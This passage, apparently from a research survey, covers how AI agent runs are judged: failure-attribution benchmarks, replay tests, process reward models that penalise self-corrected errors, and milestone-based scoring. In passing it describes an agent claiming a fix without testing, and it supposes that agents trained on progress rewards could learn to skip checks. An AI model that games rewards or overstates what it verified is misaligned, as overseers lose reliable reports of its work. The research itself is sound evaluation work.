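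They also applied the correction to ten published results on Who&When. The best rule was to name the first step every time on the short logs (15.9 percent) and the last step every time on the long logs (12.1 percent). RAFFLES, CORRECT and CHIEF are other published attribution systems.

| Published result | Logs | Accuracy | Lift in points | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Short | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
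| AgenTracer, given the correct answer | Short | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Short | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, without the answer | Short | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best original Who&When method | Short | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
| CHIEF | Long | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Long | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Long | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | Long | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
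| Best original Who&When method | Long | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

So even after the correction, several methods do find the step by reading the log. The correction matters most for the long logs, because with only 58 runs, small gains could be luck. DCFA averages 20.7 percent on those logs, the same as the AgenTracer result that did not clearly beat the rule. The all-at-once method's 3.7 percent in Wang and colleagues' tests is far below it.

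How much a method improves on position-only rules depends on which rules a researcher includes. Always naming the second step, if that counts as one, has 26 percent accuracy and beats the original Who&When result on short logs. RAFFLES, CORRECT and AgenTracer (when given the correct answer) still score well above it.

The same audit covered TRAIL, treating one marked error per log as the target. Position alone was little help in finding it. Always naming the middle step was right in 10 percent of the GAIA logs and 3 percent of the coding logs. The GPT-4o judge that never named the exact step came within two steps of it in 18 percent of logs. But a single target suits this dataset poorly. Because 81 percent of the logs have more than one marked error, a judge could name a real error and still score zero.

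Mathematics avoids many of these problems. The earlier ProcessBench (2025) tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a written solution. The flawed solutions average 5 to 9 steps, and always naming a fixed position is barely better than guessing. When Naagarajan and Streif tested two small judges on it, both beat the position-only rules on all four sets of problems. On the easiest set, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the first error in 52 percent of flawed solutions, against 19 percent for the best rule. On the hardest set, the model scored 33 percent and the best rule 23 percent. Mathematicians can usually agree on the first invalid step without asking what would have happened if it had been right, but that question is part of how the deciding step in an agent run is defined.

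### Testing a cause by replay

Asking a judge what would have happened yields only a prediction. A replay tests it:

1. Restore the agent and its environment to the moment before the suspected step.
2. Replace the step with a correct one.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end.
4. Check whether the task succeeds.

Few researchers restore a working state in mid-run and continue the same agent from there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, used two language models to review 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that did this, and the other found three. Many methods, including DCFA, have a model predict the corrected run instead of running it.

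One successful replay after correcting a step is weak evidence that the step caused the failure, because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. Suppose an agent succeeds 30 percent of the time when restarted from any early step with nothing corrected. A researcher who corrects ten harmless steps in order, with one replay each, has a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one success and blaming the wrong step. The researcher therefore needs a control group of replays that restart from the same point without the correction. If 6 of 20 uncorrected replays succeed and 17 of 20 corrected ones do, the step probably mattered.

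*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose a step again, continues the run from there, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method has so far been validated only on two artificial models of cause and effect.

*Who&When Pro* reverses the procedure to create reliable labels. It replays the start of a successful run exactly, then injects one failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known fault location. Like Mohammadi's planted faults, the injected faults may be easier to find than those agents make on their own.

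A restored environment may not behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed program instead of a language model as the agent. Copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved like each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. They differed because the snapshots left out the position of the random-number generator. When the snapshots included it, every copy matched the original run. The final outcome was the same throughout, so checking only success or failure would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing restored runs with the original before drawing conclusions from a replay.

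A researcher also has to decide whether to correct the environment or only the agent's record of it. If the agent deleted a file at step 20, removing the deletion from its message history does not restore the file. The run would then continue with the file missing and no record of its deletion, which could never happen in practice.

### Several errors, or a missing action

Replay may find no decisive step when two errors are each enough to ruin the task. Suppose a travel agent books the wrong date at step 10 and the wrong city at step 20. Correcting either one still leaves a useless ticket, so neither counts as decisive. If instead the task fails only when both errors occur, correcting either one saves it, and all the blame falls on the first error under the rule of choosing the earliest decisive step.

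Wang and colleagues adapt the definition for cases where no single correction is enough. The decisive error is then the one whose correction reduces the failure most. In one of their examples, a search agent returned incomplete definitions of a programming language at step 8. The managing agent passed them on at step 9, and a third agent invented a solution at step 12. DCFA chose step 12 because correcting it improved the simulated answer most.

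That choice depends on the order in which DCFA makes corrections. It corrects all steps up to a given point and credits each step with the improvement its correction adds. In the ticket example, correcting the date adds nothing and then correcting the city completes the repair, so step 20 gets all the credit. If DCFA corrected the city first, step 10 would get all the credit.

*Causal Agent Replay* uses *Shapley values* to handle these interactions. A correction's Shapley value is the improvement it adds, averaged over every order in which the corrections could be made. In the ticket example, each error gets half the blame, which seems a better description of what happened. But the number of combinations to test doubles with each extra error. TRAIL's logs have about four marked errors each, so each log has about 16 combinations, and each combination needs several replays.

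Omissions raise a different problem, because there is no wrong action to replace. If an agent should have checked a customer's identity and never did, adding the check at any of several steps might have saved the run. An annotator who picks the earliest of these steps faults the agent for waiting when it might still have acted in time, while one who picks the last faults whatever the agent happened to do before stopping. A developer would probably learn more from the name of the missing action than from a step number.

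The share of failures with a point of no return also varies too much to assume a typical figure. In Naagarajan and Streif's airline tasks, it ranged from 0 to 35 percent depending on the agent. It was 2 percent for retail tasks and 87 percent for a set of telecom tasks. For a coding agent, it was 8 percent if a point of no return meant that the reference fix no longer made the code pass, but 52 percent if it meant that the fix could no longer be applied as written.

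### When annotators disagree

Experts often disagree about which steps to blame. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experienced AI engineers independently mark every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the marked steps, 16 percent were chosen by all three engineers, 28 percent by two, and 56 percent by only one.

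Some of this disagreement reflects different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. In one example, an annotator expected the agents to search the web first and blamed the step where they began writing code. Another thought it was reasonable to start with code and blamed a later step. In and colleagues conclude that a single label is often wrong in principle, and that earlier tests marked reasonable answers as errors. The October 2026 paper *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* also describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous, though its method still looks for one decisive step.

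The engineers' disagreement may make it seem harder to find the deciding step than it is. They could mark as many steps as they liked, so some may have been stricter than others. Three engineers who marked different sets of steps might still have agreed on the most important one, but the study did not ask them to choose it.

Work by In and colleagues replaces the single label with a ranking, in which steps that more annotators marked come first. They ran each judge three times on the full log, ranked the steps by how often the judge picked them, and compared that ranking with the annotators' on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer logs and 0.79 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining one answer each from three different models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

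In and colleagues take these results as evidence that models are better at this task than Who&When suggests, and that the tests were at fault. The judges agree with people far more than chance would predict. But the ranking gives partial credit where Who&When gives none, so part of the improvement comes from more lenient scoring. To separate the two effects, In and colleagues could have also asked the annotators to choose one decisive step per log, then scored the same judges' answers both ways.

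## Exploration, backtracking and mistakes that were later corrected

Agents often reach the right answer by trying a wrong one first, so a good run can contain bad steps. Suppose a shop's order report shows some dates a day early, and a coding agent has to fix the bug.

1. It writes a test that reproduces the bug.
2. It reads the code that parses dates.
3. It guesses that the parser is at fault and changes it.
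4. It runs the tests. The new test still fails, and so does one that used to pass.
5. It reverts the change.
6. It follows a date through the program and finds a faulty time-zone conversion.
7. It corrects the conversion.
8. It runs all the tests, and they pass.

A second agent edits the time-zone conversion straight away and reports that the bug is fixed. It never reproduces the bug or runs a test, but its guess happens to be right.

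Say a judge gives step 3 of the first run a score of 0.2 and every other step 0.95. The judge gives both steps of the second run 0.8, because the agent checked nothing. The middle column shows the first run again, with every step from the first error onwards scored 0.2.

| Rule | Careful run, each step scored separately | Careful run, all steps from the first error scored as wrong | Lucky guess |
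|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Any-failure (threshold 0.5) | fail | fail | pass |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With separate scores, the mean and the last-step rule rank the careful run higher. If the first error counts against every later step, all four rules rank the guess higher. The mean also ranks the guess higher if the careful run has more detours. After three wrong guesses of this kind, each with its own failing test and revert, its mean would be 0.79.

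### Where the penalty comes from

One source is the way people label training data. The annotators of PRM800K stopped at the first error, and some methods treat everything after that point as wrong. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, make this a formal rule. If y is 1 for a partial solution that contains an error and 0 for one that doesn't, then:

y(first t + 1 steps) ≥ y(first t steps)

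Once a solution contains an error, nothing the model writes later can bring the label back to 0.

Gadetsky and colleagues defend first-error labels on the usual grounds that it becomes unclear what "correct" means after an error. If a solution adds two numbers properly but one of them is wrong, annotators could reasonably label the addition either way. The first-error rule also works fairly well on solutions that never backtrack. Jia and colleagues built a reward model on this rule, using only final answers as training labels. It averaged 40.2 out of 100 at finding first errors on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best of five rival methods. They restrict their main argument to reasoning without self-correction.

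The problem can also come from what the judge is able to see. A judge that scores step 3 before the agent has taken step 5 can't know about the revert. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, tells its error detector to flag only clear errors and warns that an action may look wrong in isolation but be right in context, such as scrolling to find a button. This should protect ordinary exploration, but a cautious judge could still flag the parser change, which was a real mistake.

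The combination rule can also penalise a mistake the agent later corrected, even when every label is correct and the judge has seen the whole run. The any-failure rule rejects the careful run because of step 3 alone, as it rejected TRAIL runs with harmless errors.

Agents recover from errors often enough for this to matter. In *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in video games, agents recovered from 179 of 565 first errors (32 percent) within the next ten decisions. The true share may be higher, since the count treats unclear cases and recordings that ended early as failures to recover.

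### Reward models on solutions that correct themselves

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) measured the penalty for corrected errors in maths solutions. It used two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer, one with no errors and one with errors that the model then corrected. Three existing process reward models judged whether each solution was correct.

| Reward model | Error-free solutions accepted | Self-corrected solutions accepted |
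|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

If a right answer is all that counts, every rejection here is a false fail. By that standard, the Math-Shepherd model wrongly failed 21 percent of solutions without self-correction and 73 percent of those with it. Self-correction may not explain the whole difference, because self-corrected solutions are probably longer and from harder problems.

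Yang and colleagues then used OpenAI's o1 model to label solutions past the first error. A later step was labelled wrong if it built on the error, and right if it corrected the error or started a sound new approach. Human reviewers accepted 96 percent of o1's step labels and explanations, compared with 67 percent of GPT-4o's.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on these labels chose a correct solution from 64 attempts on 81.6 percent of 500 problems, compared with 77.8 percent for the best existing model. But the labels after the first error seem to have contributed little to this improvement. Yang and colleagues trained one model on full solutions and another on solutions cut off at the first error, with extra solutions added so that both had the same number of labelled steps. Both models reached 79.2 percent. On 30 harder competition problems, the model trained on full solutions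 got seven right and the other got five, which could easily be chance. The main benefit of labelling past the first error may be that annotators get more labels from each solution. The comparison also doesn't measure the harm of marking later steps as wrong, because the second model wasn't trained on those steps.

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) scores the long thinking traces of reasoning models, which often contain false starts, at two levels. It scores each step for correctness, coherence and progress towards the final response. It also scores the overall strategy by having a model attempt the problem several times with that strategy and checking whether the attempts succeed. A trace with a sound plan can therefore receive credit even if its individual steps were clumsy.

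### Do these judges make models check their work less?

If developers use a judge to select training data, a bias against self-correction leaves fewer self-corrected solutions in that data. Suppose half of a set of correct solutions are self-corrected. At the acceptance rates above, filtering with the Math-Shepherd model would reduce the self-corrected share to about 25 percent, while filtering with the Qwen model would leave it at 47 percent. The evidence on whether a model trained on the filtered data would check its work less is indirect.

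*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trained models on maths with rewards from different process reward models and counted phrases such as "let's check" in their answers. Under a standard process reward model, these phrases hardly became more common, and accuracy collapsed early. Under the paper's own model, CRM, both the phrases and accuracy increased. This looks like evidence that step-level rewards can suppress checking. Treating reasoning after the first error as invalid can't alone explain the difference, because CRM does this too, as Gan and colleagues point out.

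A model can be rewarded for good reasoning without becoming less accurate. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded correct answers and gave extra credit to those with good reasoning. On olympiad problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 51.3 percent accuracy, compared with 46.3 percent for one rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy is weak evidence of how often a model checks its work, however. The judge rated each solution as a whole, as fatally flawed, largely correct or fully correct, so a solution with one corrected mistake could still get a good rating.

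Length penalties may more directly discourage checking. *REA-RL* (2025) adds a reflection reward because rewarding short answers alone can favour answers with no reflection. It penalises only answers in which words such as "wait" and "check" are unusually rare, to avoid encouraging overthinking.

Counting such words is a weak measure of useful checking. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when eight reasoning models went back over a candidate answer, they mostly confirmed it instead of correcting it.

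All of these experiments study written reasoning, mainly in maths. Nobody seems to have compared how much tool-using agents explore or test when they are trained with judges that differ only in how they treat corrected mistakes.

### Ways to give credit for a repair

A judge can score *progress*, the change in the chance of success that a step brings about:

progress of step t = chance of success after step t − chance of success before step t

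The table applies this to the debugging run, with invented probabilities and a starting value of 50 percent. The last column shows which mistakes have not yet been corrected.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Progress | Open errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduces the bug | 60% | +10 | None |
| 2. Reads the parser | 60% | 0 | None |
| 3. Changes the parser | 45% | −15 | Parser change |
| 4. Sees the tests fail | 60% | +15 | Parser change |
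| 5. Reverts the change | 65% | +5 | None |
| 6. Finds the real cause | 90% | +25 | None |
| 7. Corrects the conversion | 98% | +8 | None |
| 8. Sees the tests pass | 99% | +1 | None |

The failing test earns credit because the agent learns from it that its approach was wrong. The final test earns almost none because the fix was already right, so progress scores can undervalue a check that confirms good work. The result still depends on how the step scores are combined. The minimum rule would again select step 3, while the sum of the progress scores is always the final chance of success minus the starting chance, whatever detours the agent took.

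Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for maths in *Rewarding Progress*. They argue that a model may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. The measured progress also depends on which model's chance of success is used. A very strong model might succeed from any point and a very weak one from none, so with either, every step would show about zero progress. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a separate model, called the *prover*, which has to be strong enough to succeed after helpful steps but not so strong that it also succeeds after bad ones.

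In one paper's tests, a step-by-step search guided by progress was over 8 percent more accurate than writing whole solutions and ranking them with a model that scores only outcomes. Part of that gain may come from the search itself, since the comparison method did not search. Measuring an agent's chance of success directly would mean restoring the environment to its state after each step and running the rest of the task from there many times.

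A related option is to score what the agent learned. Fan and colleagues give +1 to a step that meaningfully reduces uncertainty about the task, and 0 to a reasonable attempt that leads nowhere. Judges found the 0 label hardest to apply and often gave +1 to steps that should have received 0. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later. For written reasoning, *OPERA* (2026) rewards a reflective step only if it makes the reference answer more probable. Each further gain adds less to the total reward, so padding an answer with reflections earns little extra reward. The method needs a reference answer, which many agent tasks don't have.

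Judges can also treat an error as *open until repaired*, and fail the run only if an error is still open at the end. The parser change would be open at steps 3 and 4 and closed at step 5. Fan and colleagues' labels work partly this way, since an error spreads to dependent steps until the agent corrects it. They tested judges with and without this rule by having them choose among eight runs per task. Dropping the rule lowered accuracy from 64 to 51 percent with one judge and from 58 to 53 percent with another, but raised it from 49 to 53 percent with the third. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, in which case the changes amount to about seven, three and two tasks.

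Gan and colleagues quantify the same idea with break and repair probabilities. To check whether the repair probability reflects real repairs, they had a language model label about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps. The predicted repair probability was generally higher for pairs labelled as repairs.

When reasoning backtracks, Jia and colleagues suggest keeping their strict rule but removing whatever the model has retracted and judging only what remains. They haven't tested this. For the debugging run, it would mean judging the final code changes without the abandoned parser edit.

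All of these methods need a standard for what counts as a repair. *ReTerm* (2026), which studies agents that work in a command-line terminal, marks an error as "recovered" only if the log shows the error, the corrective action and later evidence that the correction worked. The agent's claim that it fixed the error isn't enough, and neither is completing the task. By this standard, the revert at step 5 would count as a recovery only if the test results at step 8 showed that it worked.

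The last option is to judge each step with the rest of the run in view, which can give the judge reason to mark a step as wrong as well as reason to excuse it. When researchers label a step by whether sampled continuations reach the right answer, a wrong step can pass because a continuation repaired it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a model read the later reasoning for such repairs. If a later correction fixes a flaw that began in the step under review, that step counts as wrong. This method would mark step 3 as a mistake, though a separate rule could still accept the run.

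A judge monitoring a live agent will often react too late if it waits for the agent to correct its own mistakes. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and was past recovery by about step 12, but half showed no visible sign of failure until about step 16. "Past recovery" here means that the agent did not recover, not that it couldn't have.

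### Harm that a later success does not undo

Fan and colleagues contrast maths, where a model can often backtrack, with tool use, where an agent may send a wrong email or delete an essential file. The agent can apologise in a follow-up email but can't unsend the first one. If an agent posts a password publicly, changing it afterwards prevents further use of the old password but doesn't undo any access someone already gained.

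Completing the task is a poor sign that an agent has fixed its earlier mistakes. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restored the state just after each of 129 errors that agents had made on their own, then had 12 models continue from there. On tasks involving everyday apps, 84 continuations completed the task, but 40 of them left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

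On one set of tasks, open-weight models given repair instructions corrected an error in 57 runs but later undid the correction in 10 of them. A judge should therefore check for uncorrected errors at the end of the run as well as right after a repair.

It can be hard to tell which errors are reversible. Dokme and colleagues fixed 57 of the 129 errors and proved from the software's code that 15 could not be fixed. They couldn't determine whether the other 57 were fixable. A judge that reads only the transcript would usually know less than they did. For example, a deleted database can be restored if there is a backup, but the transcript may not show whether one exists.

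Other detours do no damage but waste time and money. Fan and colleagues give −1 to an agent that repeats a failed action without changing its approach, even if the repetition is harmless. That label makes sense for rating steps, but the any-failure rule would then reject a run that merely took too long.

These differences suggest handling the three kinds of problem separately. SecondChance already does much of this, with separate scores for correcting the error, protecting other data and telling the user, and another for the resources the recovery used. A judge could turn similar records into a verdict as follows.

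| Problem | Example | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible error | A wrong edit to the code | Fails the run only if still open at the end |
| Irreversible harm | Customer records deleted with no backup | Fails the run, whatever happens later |
| Inefficiency | The same failed search repeated five times | Added to a separate cost score |

Nobody seems to have tested this exact combination. It would remove the automatic penalty for repaired mistakes, but the judge would have to recognise the repairs. A judge that recognised each repair 90 percent of the time, independently, would still fail 19 percent of good runs that contained two repairs. It could also give a false pass by accepting a repair that hadn't worked. When the judge can't tell whether damage is reversible, a developer could send the run to a person.

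Under these rules, the careful debugging run would pass, with three extra steps added to its total. The lucky guess would also pass, with fewer steps, unless the task required the agent to test its fix. If the parser change at step 3 had permanently corrupted live orders, the careful run would fail even though all its tests passed at the end.

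## Judging a run against requirements and milestones

A judge can check whether a run met each of the task's requirements, instead of whether each window looks good. It can then accept the careful debugging run for meeting requirements such as correct dates in the report and passing tests, without deciding how bad the abandoned parser edit was.

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a shop's price list, raise every price by 5 percent, sort the products by name and put the new list in a shared folder. The judging has four stages.

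1. Break the task into items with yes-or-no answers. Here there are four: the copy exists, its prices are 5 percent higher, its products are in order, and it is in the shared folder. An intermediate result that the task requires and that a judge can check separately is called a *milestone* or *subgoal*.
2. Work out which items depend on others. The agent has to make the copy before it can change the prices in it, but it can sort the list at any point after that.
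3. Find the evidence for each item. It may be in the final file, in one step, or in several steps far apart.
4. Combine the answers. The run succeeds if it meets every requirement, and its *progress* is the share of requirements that it meets.

The number of verdicts now depends on the task, not on the length of the run. If a judge wrongly rejects 2 percent of met requirements and its errors are independent, it will fail 17 percent of good runs on a task with nine requirements, whether they took 50 steps or 500. In the earlier fifty-chunk example, the any-failure rule failed 64 percent of good runs at the same error rate. But the judge still has to find the evidence, which is probably harder in a longer run.

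A judge can also look for milestones one segment at a time. *AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of phone-operating agents, splits each run into ten-step segments. GPT-4o looks for the first milestone in the first segment. If it finds the milestone, it returns the step that completed it and looks for the next one from that step. Otherwise, it looks for the same milestone in the next segment. When several milestones can come in any order, it looks for them together.

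In this design, the judge doesn't move on to later milestones until it finds the current one, so missing a completed milestone can also keep a run from getting credit for the later ones. If the judge permanently missed 5 percent of completed milestones, perfect runs with nine ordered milestones would get an average progress score of 78 percent, not 95.

### Labels for every step

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a judge can track progress through subgoals. Its September 2026 dataset has 305 desktop-computer tasks with 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. One task asks for a quarterly business review with a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck. It has 13 subgoals, from creating the spreadsheet to styling the slides. A language model wrote the subgoals, and people checked and corrected them. The dataset leaves out tasks whose subgoals don't depend on one another.

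The runs average about 55 steps. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. This produced 67,264 labels, four for each step. Annotating a run took between 5 and 20 hours. A reviewer independently labelled each run and sent it back for rework if the reviewer and annotator disagreed on more than 5 percent of the steps.

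The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with the human reviewers. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" labels so that the rarer label counts as much as the common one.

| Label | Judge | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Complete | 94.3 | 97.6 |

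Completion usually leaves something visible, such as a saved file or a slide with the right title. Progress is harder to define. Wang and colleagues give the example of a step that a judge could reasonably label either way, because it adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug.

Ambiguity can't explain the whole gap, because the human reviewers scored 94.1 on the same label. They had detailed guidelines on what counts as progress, whereas the judge was only asked, according to the published prompt, whether each subgoal is "being progressed towards". Giving the judge the same guidelines might close some of the gap.

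The completion score also leaves out some difficult steps, since it covers only those where the judge got the other three labels right. On a measure without that filter, the judge still came close to the human reviewers, getting the final status of 94.1 percent of subgoals right, compared with their 95.6 percent.

Raising Sol's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its completion score from 67.8 to 94.3 but lowered its feasibility score from 67.5 to 61.9. At the highest setting, Sol labelled 5 percent of steps as working on something infeasible, while the annotators labelled 15 percent.

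### From hundreds of calls to one

The first version of this judge used a separate call for each pair of step and subgoal to check whether the step targeted the subgoal, then checked feasibility, progress and completion. An average run needed about 500 calls for the first check alone, although they could all run in parallel. These calls also did not account for the order of the subgoals.

The second version made one call per step and told the judge which subgoals the earlier steps had targeted. That takes about 55 calls for an average run, but they have to run one after another. Wang and colleagues then noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from its earlier calls. The final version therefore sends the whole run in one call, about 145,000 tokens on average, and gets back labels for every step. Fan and colleagues' judge also reads the whole transcript and returns step-level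 labels.

A single request could contain hundreds of screenshots and reach 500 megabytes, and only the GPT-5.6 models handled such requests. Judging all 305 runs cost about $250 with Sol and $15 with Luna, the smallest model, which judged 91.2 percent of subgoals correctly.

The paper gives no accuracy figures for the first two versions. It describes what worked in practice and doesn't test whether one call is more accurate than many.

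### When one label completes a subgoal

A subgoal counts as complete if the judge labels any step as completing it. This is the any-failure rule in reverse, so one false "complete" label passes an unfinished subgoal. Unfinished subgoals also give the judge more chances to make that mistake, because those on which the agent made some progress averaged 18.7 steps, compared with 6.2 for completed ones.

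If the judge wrongly labelled 1 percent of steps as completing a subgoal, and its errors were independent, it would pass 17 percent of unfinished subgoals that lasted 18.7 steps. To keep that figure at 5 percent, it could mislabel only 0.27 percent of steps. But under this rule, a judge that labels the completion one step late still gets the subgoal's final status right.

Wrongly marking a subgoal complete doesn't always make the run pass. If an agent gets stuck on the fourth of nine subgoals, the error adds 11 percentage points to its progress, but the run still fails because five subgoals remain. The risk of wrongly passing the run is greatest when only one subgoal is unfinished.

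The benchmark's main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, but the published checks of the judge cover only individual subgoals and average progress. If the judge's errors, 5.9 percent of its verdicts, fell evenly and independently, it would wrongly fail about 42 percent of successful runs with nine subgoals. The judge later passed 78 percent of the runs by one agent, Opus 4.8, so its errors are probably clustered in a few runs or less common on completed subgoals. It is hard to say more without a published false-pass or false-fail rate for whole runs.

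Agents can also rank differently on the two measures. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more of the feasible subgoals than Opus 4.8 (93.1 percent against 86.7), but Opus completed every subgoal in slightly more tasks (77.7 percent against 74.8).

### When the agent undoes a finished milestone

In one run of the price-list task, the agent raises the prices at step 12. At step 25 it sorts by the wrong column and presses "undo" twice, which also reverses the price rise. It then sorts correctly and shares the list with the old prices. In another run, the agent meets all four requirements by step 31 but then accidentally reverses the price rise before closing the shared file.

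Let zₖₜ be 1 if requirement k holds after step t and 0 if it doesn't. With m requirements and a final step T, there are at least three ways to calculate progress.

| Measure | Formula | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each requirement held at some point | (1/m) Σₖ maxₜ zₖₜ | 100% | 100% |
| Best single state | maxₜ (1/m) Σₖ zₖₜ | 75% | 100% |
| Final state | (1/m) Σₖ zₖT | 75% | 75% |

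The any-step rule in OSWorld-Pro works like the first measure. Its guidelines instruct annotators to count only completions in the final attempt after an agent restarts or changes its method, but the judge's published prompt omits this instruction. The prompt also forbids labelling a step as work on an earlier subgoal once the agent has moved on, so if the agent went back to restore the price rise, the judge would have no correct label for the repair.

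*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for measuring partial progress, used the second measure for tasks with separate subgoals. An agent that reaches the right state and then spoils it keeps full credit, which makes sense for measuring how far the agent got but not for deciding whether to accept its work.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, instead calculated progress after every step from the requirements verified at that point, so progress could drop when an agent overwrote correct work. If a run reached 100 percent but the benchmark's automatic check failed it, human reviewers checked whether the completed state had lasted and whether the agent had given the required answer. Across four settings with 165 tasks each, they found 9 to 14 runs that the check had wrongly failed, a false-fail rate of about 16 to 25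 percent. They reviewed only runs that the check had failed, so the audit did not measure a false-pass rate.

Checking every requirement again at the end of a run can catch milestones that were met but later undone. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that saves the computer's state after each milestone so that an agent can continue from there. After the last milestone, the task's original verifier checks all the requirements, including those met earlier. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test with an average of 27 checkpoints per task, scores only the final state and doesn't require the agent to reach the checkpoints in a fixed order.

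The final state of a run may not show whether the agent asked for permission before deleting a file, or whether it briefly exceeded a spending limit. The judge therefore needs to know when each requirement has to hold.

| When it has to hold | Example | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| At some point | The agent asks the customer to confirm the address | One step that shows it |
| At the end | The prices are 5 percent higher | The final state |
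| Throughout | Spending stays within the budget | No violation at any step |

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test of personal-assistant agents, makes a similar distinction. Some of its checks apply when an action is due, some to the whole run, and some to what the agent leaves behind. *GUI-CC* (2026) tests models that predict what a screen will show next. When a milestone has to persist, the judge is prompted to require later evidence, not just an earlier screenshot in which the milestone briefly held.

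### When checking counts as progress

Annotators for OSWorld-Pro count checking as progress only if it materially helps to assess the subgoal, for instance by revealing that the previous approach was wrong. In the debugging run, the failed tests at step 4 would count, but the passing tests at step 8 probably wouldn't. This roughly matches the progress scores calculated earlier.

This rule affects how efficient agents look, but it doesn't directly change the verdict on a run, which depends only on completion. GPT-5.6 Sol took 4.9 steps per completed subgoal and Sonnet 5 took 9.9. Wang and colleagues interpret a low figure as a sign of fewer detours and less unnecessary checking. Some extra steps are plainly wasteful, such as the 59 that Opus 5 once spent on irrelevant actions, but others may be useful checks that found nothing wrong.

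The rule would matter more if developers rewarded agents for progress during training, because an agent could then learn to skip any check it expected to pass. If a task needs a final test, developers can avoid this by listing the test as a subgoal.

### How partial credit developed

Ma and colleagues wrote the subgoals for AgentBoard by hand in 2024, because the models of the time couldn't write them accurately. Fixed text-matching rules checked whether an agent had reached each one. The scores correlated above 0.95 with progress ratings by four of the paper's authors. The scores also separated weak models that success rates barely distinguished. Llama 2 13B completed 2.1 percent of tasks and Mistral 7B completed 3.9 percent, but their average progress was 18.9 and 24.6 percent. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) replaced the matching rules with a language-model judge and a short grading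 note for each subgoal.

*TheAgentCompany* (2024), which tests agents on office tasks, gives points for checkpoints but reserves half the score for finishing the task:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns nine of ten points scores 45 percent, and one that earns all ten scores 100. This keeps an agent from getting a high score by nearly finishing every task.

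The score also depends on how checks are grouped. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests agents that gather and present information, and it divides each checkpoint into smaller checks. Suppose a task has four checkpoints with five checks each, and the agent fails one check in each of two checkpoints. The strictest measure gives 0 if the agent fails any check, so it gives 0 here. Counting fully passed checkpoints gives 50 percent, and averaging the share of checks passed in each checkpoint gives 90 percent. With one point per check, the formula from *TheAgentCompany* would give 45 percent.

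*VibeLifeBench* gives safety checks more weight so that routine successes can't hide a dangerous act. But weighting alone may not make an unsafe run fail. If an agent passes 20 routine checks worth one point each and fails a privacy check worth ten, it still scores 67 percent. A developer who wants to reject that run needs to make the privacy check mandatory.

### Key points for web agents

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, one of the judges that Rosset and colleagues compared with their verifier. A model first lists the task's key points, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In a final call, it receives the key points, those screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the run succeeded. It doesn't have to return a separate verdict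 on each key point, so there is no fixed rule for combining verdicts.

WebJudge, using OpenAI's o4-mini, matched human judgments on 85.7 percent of runs from six agents that each attempted 300 tasks. WebVoyager's judge, which has no list of key points, matched them on 78.7 percent with the same model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because WebJudge also selects screenshots and ignores the agent's final answer, which can contain false claims.

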